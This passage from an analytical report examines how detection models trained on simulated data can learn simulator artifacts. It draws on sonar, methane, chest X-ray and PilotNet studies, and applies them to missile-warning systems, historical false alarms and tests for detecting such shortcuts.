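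The researchers simulated the cylinders with the finite-element method, which divides an object into small pieces and calculates how they move when sound hits them. The simulation reproduces both the echo from a cylinder's surface and the frequencies at which the cylinder rings. They generated more than 1,000 examples at random viewing angles and different burial depths, in sand and mud, and inserted them into real sonar data. The clutter came from 400 to 500 measured snippets (the text gives both figures).

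The team trained a network to tell the simulated cylinders from the measured clutter. They then tested it on new simulated cylinders, 87 measured views of the cylinders (72 of the larger and 15 of the smaller), and 153 new snippets of measured clutter. They ran the experiment with two representations of the same data. Ordinary sonar images show where echoes come from, and plots of echo strength by frequency and viewing angle show how the object rings.

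The network was only slightly worse on measured cylinders than on simulated ones when it used sonar images, but much worse when it used the frequency-by-angle plots. Heslinga and colleagues conclude that the size of the reality gap depends on what information the classifier uses. They note that the images were less complex and had less noise relative to the signal, and they take this to mean that the information in them was more robust.

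The result for sonar images is good evidence that simulated targets can work in this design. A network that depended entirely on an artifact could not have told the measured cylinders from clutter. A weaker artifact could still have affected the scores. The researchers compared ROC curves, which plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. If the real signature separates targets from clutter almost perfectly, the curves for simulated and measured targets can nearly coincide even when the measured targets all score lower. A detector whose threshold was chosen on simulated targets might then miss many of the measured ones.

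The experiment did not show whether the poor result for the frequency-by-angle plots came from a simulator artifact or from variation missing from the simulations. The simulated cylinders may have rung too cleanly or at slightly wrong frequencies, and the network could have learned to use this as a cue. The real seabed may also have changed the echoes in ways that the simulations did not cover.

The test was also small, with 87 targets that were repeated views of only two objects. Even if the targets had been independent, a 90 percent detection rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The researchers also knew each cylinder's dimensions and material, but they would not know the equivalent details of a foreign missile's engine and fuel.

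For missile warning, how the sensor data is represented can matter as much as the choice of simulator. A model could take infrared data as images, as brightness over time or as ratios between wavelength bands, and a simulator may reproduce one of these much better than another. Band ratios, for instance, depend heavily on how the simulator models the plume's chemistry and the atmosphere above it.

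Another TNO sonar experiment simulated both classes, with hollow steel spheres in the water as targets and solid granite spheres on the seabed as clutter. Classifiers did worst in sea conditions that were missing from their training data, and adding simulated examples from those conditions helped. The test data were also simulated, so the experiment can't show whether the classifiers would do worse on real sonar data.

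### Methane and methanol plumes

Researchers looking for methane leaks from the air or orbit use nearly the same design as the TNO team. *Multi-Platform Methane Plume Detection via Model and Domain Adaptation* (Mancoridis, Bue and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common way to train a detector for use across data sources. A weather model simulates how methane plumes drift and break up in turbulent air, and developers add these plumes to real images that contain none. One such detector, MethaNet, used images from an airborne NASA instrument, and Joyce and colleagues did the same with images from the PRISMA satellite.

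Mancoridis and colleagues think these models are unlikely to generalise well, because the simulations are too simple or treat background noise incompletely. They add that such studies often do little to test their detectors on real plumes. This is an expert judgement that they did not test. They trained their own detectors on real plumes, nearly 2,000 from the airborne instrument and 327 from EMIT, an imaging spectrometer in orbit.

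Their experiments do show how much performance can fall even when no data is simulated. A detector trained on the airborne images had an F-score of 0.52 on the EMIT images, compared with 0.74 for one trained on EMIT's own images. EMIT's pixels are about 60 metres wide, while the airborne instrument's are a few metres, and the two instruments have different noise. If the airborne plumes had been simulated, the researchers might have blamed the simulator for a loss caused by the change of sensor. A missile-warning team that trains a model on one satellite's recordings and deploys it on another could make this mistake.

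Chen and Small (2024), in *Neural Networks Based on Synthesized Training Data*, trained classifiers to detect methanol vapour with an infrared scanner pointed down from an aircraft. They made the positive examples by combining the standard formula for heat radiation, methanol's spectrum as measured in a laboratory, and a model of the radiation reaching the scanner. The negative examples came from real flights without methanol. They then tested the classifiers on real plumes, using data from airborne surveys at two test fields.

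This design gives a detector more opportunity to learn simulator artifacts than insertion does, because the radiation from the ground behind the vapour is simulated in the positive examples and real in the negative ones. The detector could therefore learn to use any error in the simulated ground or the scanner model as a sign of methanol. Methanol detection is physically closer to missile warning than sonar is, since both detect hot or cool gas in infrared against a varied background. However, methanol has a fixed spectrum that a laboratory can measure, while the spectrum of a missile's plume changes with its fuel, engine and altitude.

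### X-rays from separate sources

The best evidence on how a network behaves when each class comes from a different source is from medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that in many of the training sets, the positive images came from one source and the negative images from another. They describe this as near "worst-case confounding", because any systematic difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (University of Washington Allen School, 2021).

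The researchers rebuilt a typical training set from 408 COVID-19-positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and about 112,000 negative ones from a single US hospital. Their networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Valencia, Spain. Simpler models did no better. The loss remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image, so it was not just due to patients whose lungs looked normal.

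Heat maps showed that the networks often responded to the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive examples, also raised the predicted odds.

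Taking the two classes from more similar sources did not solve the problem. The researchers trained other networks on the Spanish data, in which both classes came from the same region and were published by the same research team. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times. These networks also did well on new images from their own sources and poorly on images from elsewhere. Likewise, a simulator that closely resembles the real sensor could still leave enough differences for a model to use.

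The networks had also learned something about the disease, but the researchers attribute only a minority of the performance to this. They warn that a network can do well at new hospitals and still rely on shortcuts. For example, it can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at any hospital, and these may correlate with the diagnosis there too.

All of these X-rays were real, so the study doesn't measure how much simulated data would differ from real sensor data. It does show that a network will use very small differences when they coincide with the label. If a missile-warning model were trained with only the attacks simulated, the differences between simulated and real data would coincide with the label just as completely.

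This also rules out unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular way to correct for differences between data sources, which trains a model to ignore whatever reveals where an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues point out that it can't work when source and label coincide, because the disease itself then reveals the source. In their study, a network that learned to turn negative X-rays into positive ones changed the lettering, the image borders, and the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19.

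Mancoridis and colleagues used the same kind of image-translating network to make EMIT's images resemble the airborne ones, which raised the airborne detector's F-score from 0.52 to 0.88. They had images with and without plumes from both instruments. But if a missile-warning team had only simulated attacks and real peacetime scenes, a network trained to make the attacks look real might erase the missiles.

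Drawing both classes from the same sources seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested COVID-19 data sets with networks that each respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate positive images from negative ones, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public data set, but not in three data sets curated by medical professionals. Developers of a warning model could run a similar test on simulated attacks and real peacetime scenes before training, but it would find only the artifacts they had thought to look for.

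## What the failure would do inside a warning system

A model that relies on a simulator artifact can miss real launches and raise false alarms over harmless scenes that resemble simulated attacks. The damage from either error depends on the other sensors and on the people who check the alerts.

### The cost of each error

According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), infrared satellites should normally detect missiles first, shortly after launch. Coastal radars should pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and other radars should pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes later. If the satellite model misses a launch, the radars may still catch it, but commanders lose the time in between. Soviet leaders would have lost about half their warning, because their radars gave up to 15 minutes' notice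 and satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30 (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

A model may also detect some of the missiles in an attack and miss the rest. The two-feature detector in "Why training favours an artifact over the signature" catches 9 percent of real attacks. If a model scored each missile separately at the same detection rate, it would report about five missiles out of 55 and warn commanders of a much smaller attack than the real one.

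The worst result of a false alarm would be a nuclear response to an attack that isn't happening. Even a brief alarm can lead commanders to ready their forces. In June 1980, a faulty chip made US displays show missile launches, and the duty controller at Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pacific Command's airborne command post also took off.

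### What peacetime operation can reveal

In peacetime, every alarm is false, so staff can count and investigate the model's false alarms, but they can't measure how often it would miss an attack because no attacks occur. A satellite that records 3 million scenes a year therefore provides 3 million tests of the false-alarm rate and none of the detection rate. Recordings of real launches can partly fill this gap (see "Tests that use real launches").

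Staff have had plenty of practice with false indications. Between January 1979 and June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, US command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. That is about seven a day, but a missed launch would not have led to a conference.

This imbalance can make a flawed model worse over time. Suppose the two-feature detector raises too many false alarms over peacetime scenes that carry the artifact, and its developers respond by raising the threshold from 10 to 16. The share of those scenes that raise an alarm falls from 91 to 50 percent, but the detection rate for real attacks also falls, from 9 to 0.4 percent, and staff would notice only the drop in false alarms. Adding those scenes to the training data, labelled as peacetime, would instead weaken the link between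 the artifact and an attack.

### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

US missile warning has long relied on what Hart and Goldwater call dual phenomenology, which means checking the plume's heat against the missile's radar echo. A sun glint can fool an infrared sensor but produces no radar echo.

Satellites can also provide a check on radar warnings. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket whose speed and altitude resembled those of a US Trident missile. Forden and colleagues believe that Russian leaders dismissed the threat partly because their satellites detected no launches from US missile fields.

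With learned models, the protection depends on whether the two models make mistakes on the same scenes. Suppose an infrared model and a radar model each miss 10 percent of attacks and raise false alarms in 1 percent of peacetime scenes. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Rule and error | Independent errors | Errors that always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either model detects an attack: attacks missed | 1% | 10% |
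| Alarm if either model detects an attack: false alarms | 2% | 1% |
| Alarm only if both models detect an attack: attacks missed | 19% | 10% |
| Alarm only if both models detect an attack: false alarms | 0.01% | 1% |

Engineers use the first rule to reduce misses and the second to reduce false alarms. If the two models always make the same errors, neither rule helps.

Most real cases would fall in between. If each model misses a share p of attacks and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

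p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10 percent, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from 1 to 2.8 percent.

Two detection models that share a scenario generator could miss the same attacks. Suppose 5 percent of real attacks follow a flight path that the generator never produces, and both models miss all of them. If each model misses 10 percent of attacks overall, and their other misses are independent, 5.3 percent of attacks get past both models.

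Some artifacts, such as the sharp edge of a pasted plume, have no counterpart in radar data, so a second sensor should protect well against them. But when a generator produces matching infrared and radar data, both models train on the same launch times, flight paths and numbers of missiles. Dual phenomenology therefore protects less against scenario conventions than against rendering errors.

A single model that combines satellite and radar data could learn another artifact. Because a simulator calculates both tracks from one scripted flight, they may line up exactly, while real satellites and radars have small errors in timing and position. A model that relies on exact alignment could reject a genuine pair of detections, unless the developers add realistic misalignment to the simulated tracks.

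### The NORAD alarm of November 1979

Simulated attack data has entered a live warning system at least once. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado reported a mass missile attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that someone had inadvertently fed test scenario data into the live computers. Forden and colleagues describe the source as a training tape, while the U.S. Space Force describes it as a software test with hundreds of artificial launch messages, intended for an offline backup system.

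Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to the president in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that they were not real. But the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. Officials at other command centres noticed the contradiction within a minute, and a conference judged the threat false in under six minutes. By then, air defence aircraft had scrambled. A flying command post also took off, but no nuclear-armed aircraft did.

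The incident shows that simulated data can look real enough to make trained staff start emergency procedures. It didn't involve machine learning, so it is not evidence that models learn simulator artifacts.

The 1979 error also shows why it matters where an error enters the system. The test data entered after the sensors, so the sensors' own reports contradicted it. A learned detector would process the sensor data before most people saw it, and its mistakes could affect every display that depended on its output. To find the mistake, staff would need the raw data or the output of a separate detection method. Forden and colleagues credit raw data from the Defense Support Program satellites with exposing the 1979 error. Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired the last two of these satellites.

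After the alarm, NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test facility to keep test data away from the live computers. A similar separation would not help with a model trained on simulations, because what the model learned from the simulator is stored in its parameters, which are part of the live system.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 involved real sensor data. Soviet satellites viewed US missile fields near the edge of the Earth's disc, so missile plumes appeared against black space, and a long stretch of atmosphere absorbed much of the sunlight reflected from clouds and the ground.

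Forden and colleagues think this arrangement failed because the satellite, the sun and a missile field in Montana lined up, which was possible near the autumn equinox. High clouds above the field could then have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. The researchers present this explanation as a guess based on their analysis, but it fits Podvig's 2002 study of the Russian early-warning system, which says the alarm was later attributed to software that could not handle sun reflections.

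This was clutter that the designers had not allowed for, not a simulator artifact. A simulator would have reproduced it only if the programmers had thought to include mirror-like clouds and the right alignment. Real peacetime recordings could also have missed it if the satellite had made them at other times of year.

The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup. The two angles were different enough that at least one satellite would always have a view without reflections. This is a good defence against sun glints but not against a learned artifact, because a real plume without the artifact could go undetected from both angles if both satellites used the same model.

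### What is publicly known about machine learning in missile warning

The 2024 SIPRI paper described launch detection as rule-based, but at least one US system may have changed since then. Matt McHugh, an executive at the contractor SciTec, said that the company's software for FORGE, a ground system that processes missile-warning data, includes "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system much more sensitive (Oxford, 2025, *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*). The Space Force accepted this software for operations on 23 September 2025. Space Systems Command defines such acceptance as official approval that a system is ready for real-world use.

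McHugh's statement is the strongest public sign that machine learning is already part of operational US missile warning. However, it comes from the company selling the software, and McHugh doesn't explain what the learned models do or what data they were trained on. They might detect launches or only clean up images for other software. The Space Force's Space Operations Command said in its announcement that the delivery improves speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack.

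Software that finds faint plumes and passes them to operators is a detection aid. Characterising an attack goes further and includes determining the missiles' type and number, who launched them and where they are heading. Public sources from 2026 describe using AI for characterisation as a possibility or a goal. In March 2026, Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* gave the example of an application that could help warning operators instantly determine a missile's type.

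In September, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that combines video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports to detect, characterise and attribute events. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

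Scenario conventions are probably a greater risk for characterisation than for detection. Developers can check a detection aid against recordings of single launches, but a model that judges the size and purpose of a nuclear attack has only scripted attacks to learn from.

Public statements don't specify how much human review there would be. The Defense Innovation Unit wants alerts that can support analysts who take part in each decision, people who supervise the system, or automated workflows. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that the head of US Strategic Command, Correll, has called for AI development that "preserves human judgment". That general aim doesn't specify which warning data a person would check.

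### Whether people would catch the error

People have a good record of catching false alarms. In June 1980, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the attack was not real. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the reported launches followed no logical pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. They add that only trained personnel could order a response, and conclude that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war. Brown also found the handling of the 1979 alarm largely reassuring. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

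A learned model's false alarm might lack two of the clues that helped staff recognize the false alarm in 1980. Every command post could receive the same result, and the pattern could look logical because the model would be responding to a scene that resembled a simulated attack. Staff could still check the other sensors, which is a strong safeguard if those sensors don't share the error.

Missed launches are harder for people to catch than false alarms because they produce no alert to review. Staff can manage seven conferences a day to review alerts, but they could not closely inspect the thousands of scenes a sensor records in that time. A radar detection could prompt them to look again at the infrared images. They could also run an older, rule-based detector alongside the learned one and investigate when the two disagreed.

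The reasoning that helped people reject false alarms could also lead them to reject a real one. In 1979, officials took the lack of satellite detections as evidence that there was no attack. If a flawed model had caused the satellites to miss real missiles, the same reasoning would have led officials to dismiss a correct radar warning. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in 1983, doubted the alarm because he expected a US attack to involve far more than five missiles. He was right, but a model that detected only 9 percent of a 55-missile attack would also report about five.

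There may be little time to resolve such a conflict. In 1979, eight minutes passed between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The same delay would leave 22 minutes of an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight. But Forden and colleagues estimated in 2000 that Trident missiles from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than 10 minutes after radar first detected them, which would leave about two minutes. Faster software could give people more time to compare the sensors, provided they can still see data that the model has not filtered.

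## Tests that change the simulated scene

Developers can check whether a model relies on simulator artifacts even if they have no data from a real attack. They can remove the missile from a simulated scene, change a suspected artifact, switch to a different simulator, or map which pixels and frames affect the model's output. Each test misses some artifacts that another can find.

### Removing the missile

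Developers check whether a model responds to the missile at all by deleting the missile from the script of a simulated attack and rendering the scene again with the same background, weather and random numbers. They repeat this for perhaps 1,000 attacks and measure the share of scenes without the missile that still raise an alarm. If the model relies on the missile, this share should be close to its false-alarm rate on peacetime scenes. A much higher share means that something else in the attack scenes sets off the alarm, such as the weather, the launch site or the time of day.

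If the missile is removed from the scene but the artifact in "Why training favours an artifact over the signature" stays, the two-feature detector raises an alarm on 91 percent of the emptied scenes, compared with 1.3 percent of peacetime scenes.

The way developers remove the missile affects which artifacts they can find. Deleting it from the script also skips every step that the simulator runs only for missiles, such as pasting in the plume or compressing the image again. If developers instead keep those steps and set the plume's brightness to zero, the traces of those steps stay in the image. If the model raises more alarms on these scenes than on scenes with no missile in the script, it has learned one of these traces. Developers also have to remove the missile's real effects on its surroundings, such as light on nearby cloud, because a good model may use them.

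Rendering the scene again is better than covering the missile with a black patch, because the model may react to the patch itself, as with the blacked-out radar images. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) describes how replacing a feature with zeros can make the feature look more important than it is.

Removing the missile from the simulated scene can't reveal whether a model relies on artifacts in the plume, such as sharp edges, repeated textures and missing noise. These artifacts disappear with the missile, so a model that relies on them still passes the test.

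A model that raises alarms on scenes with the missile removed may still be able to detect missiles. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined a data set of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on these images did well on complete images, on backgrounds alone and on animals alone. A launch-detection model could likewise respond to either the artifact or the missile alone. To check whether it can detect a missile without the artifact, developers have to keep the missile in the scene and change the artifact.

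### Changing one suspected artifact

For this test, developers render the same launch twice, changing one property that shouldn't matter, such as moving the launch from frame 10 to frame 25 or drawing the plume with a different texture. If the score drops consistently across many such pairs, the model relies on that property.

Tests that change noise or blur are harder to interpret, because any detector does worse when noise hides a faint plume. A fair test changes the artifact but leaves the plume about as easy to detect. In the noise example in "Traces left by rendering and idealised noise", pasted plumes fluctuated by 100 electrons instead of 122. Correcting this hardly affects how far a plume of 5,000 electrons stands out from its background. A large drop in the score would therefore mean that the model was using the plume's unnaturally small fluctuations.

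Developers can also add the artifact to scenes without a missile. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a "spurious score" for this kind of test. For launch detection, the score is the share of peacetime scenes, among those that trigger no alarm, that trigger one after developers add the artifact. The paper counts a model as reliant on the artifact if its score is above 0.85 and as normal if it is below 0.1. The two-feature detector would score 0.91, and a detector that used only the missile signature would score 0.

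The main weakness of these tests is that developers can check only for artifacts they suspect. Zhou and colleagues point out that, for almost all data sets, no one can realistically anticipate every artifact.

Changing one artifact at a time can also miss artifacts that substitute for each other. Suppose a model raises an alarm if a plume has either a sharp edge or too little noise. Correcting only the edge or only the noise leaves the alarm in place, so both artifacts look harmless. Developers would have to correct both together, and ten suspected artifacts already make 45 pairs to test.

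### How NVIDIA caught a network following artifacts

A detailed example of such a test comes from self-driving cars. PilotNet was an experimental NVIDIA network that took images from a car's camera and produced a path for the car to follow. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the network learned to use flaws in its simulated images and how the researchers discovered this.

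The simulator replayed video from real drives while PilotNet steered. Whenever the simulated car left the human driver's path, the software warped the recorded images to approximate what the camera would have recorded from the new position. The warping assumed the world was flat, so it distorted anything that stood above the ground, such as a lamppost.

The researchers had also warped the training images, shifting each one to the side and pairing it with a path back so that the network could learn to recover after drifting. But the distortion depended on the distance from the human driver's path, which was also the path the network was trained to return to. The network could therefore do well by choosing the path with the least distortion, whatever the road looked like.

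The team mainly measured the average distance between failures, counting a failure in simulation whenever a wheel touched the edge of the car's lane. At first, improvements in the simulator matched improvements on the road. In mid-2019, the team added training data and adjusted the network's design and data sampling. The simulated distance between failures kept increasing, but the car became less stable on real roads, where there was no warping for the network to follow.

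The researchers concluded that they had contributed to the problem by keeping the changes that raised the simulated score. In effect, they had been training the network by hand to do well in the simulator. A launch-detection team that chooses between models by their scores on simulated scenes runs the same risk.

The first clue came from recordings of lane changes accidentally included in the simulated tests. The networks had learned only to stay in their lane, yet they changed lanes perfectly in these simulations. The researchers realised that the networks were following the warping artifacts, which led them along the human driver's path.

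To measure this, the team drove the same route on New Jersey's Garden State Parkway twice in the same lane, once near its left edge and once near its right, and ran a simulation from each recording. A network that follows the road should drive in the same part of the lane in both simulations, while one that follows the artifacts should drive further left in the first and further right in the second.

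The researchers turned the result into a score for what they called "model affinity to perturbation artifacts":

score = ½ | (y_L − y_avg)/h_L + (y_R − y_avg)/h_R | × 100%

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the left and right simulations, and y_avg is their average. The human driver's distances are h_L and h_R. All distances are in metres, positive to the left and negative to the right.

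In the researchers' example, the human drove 1 metre left of centre and then 1 metre right of it, so h_L = 1 and h_R = −1. The network drove half a metre to the left and then half a metre to the right, so y_L = 0.5, y_R = −0.5 and y_avg = 0. The score is

½ | 0.5/1 + (−0.5)/(−1) | × 100% = 50%

A network that copied the human exactly would score 100 percent, and one that ignored the artifacts would score 0. Subtracting y_avg keeps a constant offset to one side from affecting the score. If the network that scored 50 percent also drove 20 centimetres too far left in both simulations, its distances would be 0.7 and −0.3 and its score wouldn't change, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that a network drives well.

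Networks trained to follow the human driver's path often scored above 50 percent. Bojarski and colleagues then trained networks to follow the centre of the lane instead, which people had marked by hand. Human drivers wander randomly around the centre, so the artifacts no longer indicated where to steer. The new networks scored below 5 percent. Bojarski and colleagues report that the new networks drove very well on real roads, but give no figures.

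Inspecting the images would not have been enough to find the problem. Networks also followed artifacts in synthetic images of a flat world, which had no lampposts to distort. The researchers say networks can use subtle differences between pixels that people can't see.

The PilotNet case is strong evidence that a network can score better in simulation while getting worse in reality. However, PilotNet steers cars, and its team could notice the decline on a real road. A launch-detection team has no equivalent real-world test, but it could look in simulation for the equivalent of PilotNet's perfect lane changes. For instance, it could render launches that no sensor could detect, such as ones with the plume completely hidden by thick cloud. A model that still detected them would have to be using something other than the plume.

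### A proposed paired test for launch detection

A similar test for launch detection could work as follows. This is a proposal, not an established method, and the numbers are invented.

Developers render each scripted launch in three versions, with the same background and random numbers. The first contains the missile and the suspected artifact, the second contains only the missile, and the third contains neither. Let L be the average log-odds of an attack that the model gives to a version. The model's reliance on the artifact is then

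R = [ L(missile and artifact) − L(missile only) ] / [ L(missile and artifact) − L(neither) ] × 100%

R is 0 if removing the artifact makes no difference. It is 100 percent if a missile without the artifact scores no higher than an empty scene. The two detectors from the earlier worked example would give these results:

| Detector | Missile and artifact | Missile only | Neither | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
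| Both features | 10 | −6 | −10 | 80% |
| Signature alone | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0% |

Adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change R, just as a constant bias doesn't change NVIDIA's score. If the artifact's effect depends on whether a missile is present, R also depends on whether developers remove the missile or the artifact first. They could add a version of the scene with only the artifact and average over both orders, as the Shapley values for the MSTAR radar images do.

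Developers would also need to measure how much scores vary by chance, which they could do by rendering the same launches again with new random noise. If the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 2, their average over 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.06, so even a small effect would show up.

The version without the artifact is the hardest part to get right. To remove a plume's sharp edge, the simulator has to replace it with another edge, which may be unnatural in a different way. Developers could try several kinds of edge and check whether the score depends on the kind used. A low R for one artifact would still not rule out that the model relies on others.

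### Testing on a held-out simulator

A held-out simulator can reveal artifacts that no one has thought of. Developers train the model on scenes from one simulator and test it on scenes from another, built independently and used only for testing. A large drop in the detection rate suggests that the model relied on artifacts of the first simulator, especially if it misses bright plumes in clear sky.

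The drop could also occur because the second simulator includes conditions that the first lacks, or because it may be wrong. Developers can narrow down the cause by running both simulators from the same scripts, with the same missiles, flight paths and weather. Any remaining difference then comes from how the simulators draw the scene. This comparison can't reveal scenario conventions, so developers need to test for those with scripts written by a different team.

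Simulators with different names may share code, measurements or assumptions. Two teams may calculate the atmosphere with the same standard program, such as LOWTRAN, or base a foreign missile's plume on the same intelligence estimate. US developers rely so heavily on ASSET that a US team might struggle to find a simulator that shares nothing with it. Tests in NVIDIA's simulator did not reveal PilotNet's reliance on artifacts because the simulator used the same warping as the training images.

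Testing on a held-out simulator can hide most of a failure even if that simulator only partly shares the artifact. In the two-feature example, the artifact averages 4 in simulated attacks. If it averages 2 in attacks from the held-out simulator, the detection rate there is 67 percent, down from 98.7 percent. Developers might accept this drop as an ordinary reality gap, although the detector would catch only 9 percent of real attacks. If both simulators produced the artifact at full strength, the detection rate would not drop. Finding an error that every simulator shares requires a comparison with real recordings (see "Tests that use real launches").

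A held-out simulator also loses its value if developers use it too often. If they test every new version of a model on it and keep the versions that do well, they may select for ones that use its artifacts too.

### Mapping which pixels and frames matter

Researchers make the heat maps described earlier, also called saliency maps, in several ways. Some methods calculate how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Others hide many random parts of an image and record how the score changes. For a sequence of frames, developers can make a map of each frame and compare the totals.

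Testers would then check whether the pixels that most influence the model's output are where the missile is. Large contributions from a coastline, the image border or the frames before launch would suggest that the model is relying on a shortcut.

In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024), Mital, Malzard and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute and the US Army Research Laboratory used such maps to improve simulated infrared images. They trained a detector to recognise eight types of vehicle at night. The real training images showed the vehicles from different angles than the real test images did, so the researchers used a game engine to make synthetic images of the angles missing from the training set.

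They then looked for pairs of vehicles that the detector confused and made maps with SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values by hiding random parts of an image. The detector had mistaken SUVs for BTR-70 armoured personnel carriers 57 times. In these cases it relied on the SUV's hot bonnet, which looked like the BTR-70's hot exhaust, and made little use of the SUV's rear.

The synthetic SUVs had reflections that the real ones lacked. When the researchers made the surface duller, the detector relied more on the rear, and errors between the two vehicles fell from 57 to 24. The detector also confused the BTR-70 with an anti-aircraft vehicle that had a hot engine panel. The researchers made the synthetic panel much darker than the real one so that the detector would depend on it less.

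| Training images | Score on real test images (mAP50) |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 90.0% |
| Real and original synthetic images | 94.6% |
| With duller SUVs | 95.7% |
| With darker engine panels | 95.7% |
| With both changes | 96.1% |

The score is mAP50, the lenient version of mean average precision used in the drone experiments. Each figure averages four training runs. Both changes together also improved two larger versions of the detector, by 0.8 and 1.1 points.

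The shiny surface was a simulator artifact, and the maps helped the researchers find and correct it. But most of the improvement, 4.6 of the 6.1 points, came from adding the synthetic images before this correction. The researchers also describe making the maps from test images, so some of the later gain may be specific to those images. A launch-detection team would have no real attack images to make such maps from. Its plumes would also be only a few pixels wide, without distinct parts like a bonnet or rear.

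### What saliency maps miss

A saliency map shows where a model finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. In the noise example, the artifact is the steadiness of the plume's pixels. A map would highlight the plume whether the model had learned this artifact or the real signature, so developers could easily mistake a flawed model for a sound one.

Artifacts spread across an image are also hard to map. Zhou and colleagues tested five mapping methods on photographs of birds. They assigned the labels at random, so the birds could not predict the label, and then altered part of every image in one class. The alterations were blur, brightness, colour, pixel noise and a watermark. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95 percent, which they could do only by using the alteration.

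No method consistently put nearly all the weight on the altered region, as a correct map of these networks would. When the region covered 40 percent of the image, the best method, SHAP, put an average of 69 percent of the weight there, compared with 40 percent for a random map. The methods also tended to reveal a watermark's presence better than its absence. That would matter for a launch-detection model that treated a lack of dead pixels as a sign of attack, because a map would have nothing to highlight.

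Adebayo and colleagues found similar problems with X-rays and photographs of dogs. The maps could reveal a hospital tag when the researchers knew to look for it, but they did not reliably reveal a blurred background. The maps also highlighted tags that a network was not using, so a map that highlights an artifact doesn't prove that the model relies on it.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among participants who didn't know that the classifier might rely on an artifact, the median rating without any explanation of its decisions was 4 for both the normal and the faulty classifier. With a saliency map, the median was 4 for the normal classifier and 3 for the faulty one, a drop that fell short of rejection. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response to this work,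 argues that some explanation methods may be effective even when the artifact is unknown.

Recent results are still strongest for small, visible artifacts. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on photographs in which every photograph of a car had a small white square in the corner. On new images with the square, the strongest point of a simple saliency map was on the square 96 percent of the time, and the Grad-CAM method found it every time. On images without the square, the simple map still pointed to that corner 56 percent of the time, and Grad-CAM did so 92 percent of the time. The textbook warns that the maps help only people who know to check.

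Diffuse artifacts remain difficult to find and remove. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses explanations to find artifacts and remove them from training data. When horizontal or dotted patterns were spread across the images, Shapley sampling and three other existing methods produced models no better than the original. Simulated noise hardly stands out, and *Feature salience* (2026), which uses watermarks and image lightness, concludes that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is.

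The PilotNet team also had saliency maps, which they could watch on a screen in the car. The maps showed the network using lane markings, kerbs and parked cars. But the researchers say they got their first hint of the problem from the lane changes.

### Searching for unknown artifacts

Some newer methods search for shortcuts without a list of suspected ones, but they usually assume something about what a shortcut looks like. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, assume that the shortcut is small. They place a second network, called a lens, in front of the classifier and train it to make the classifier fail by altering a small part of each image. The classifier then has to learn from what remains, and developers can see from the alterations what it had been using.

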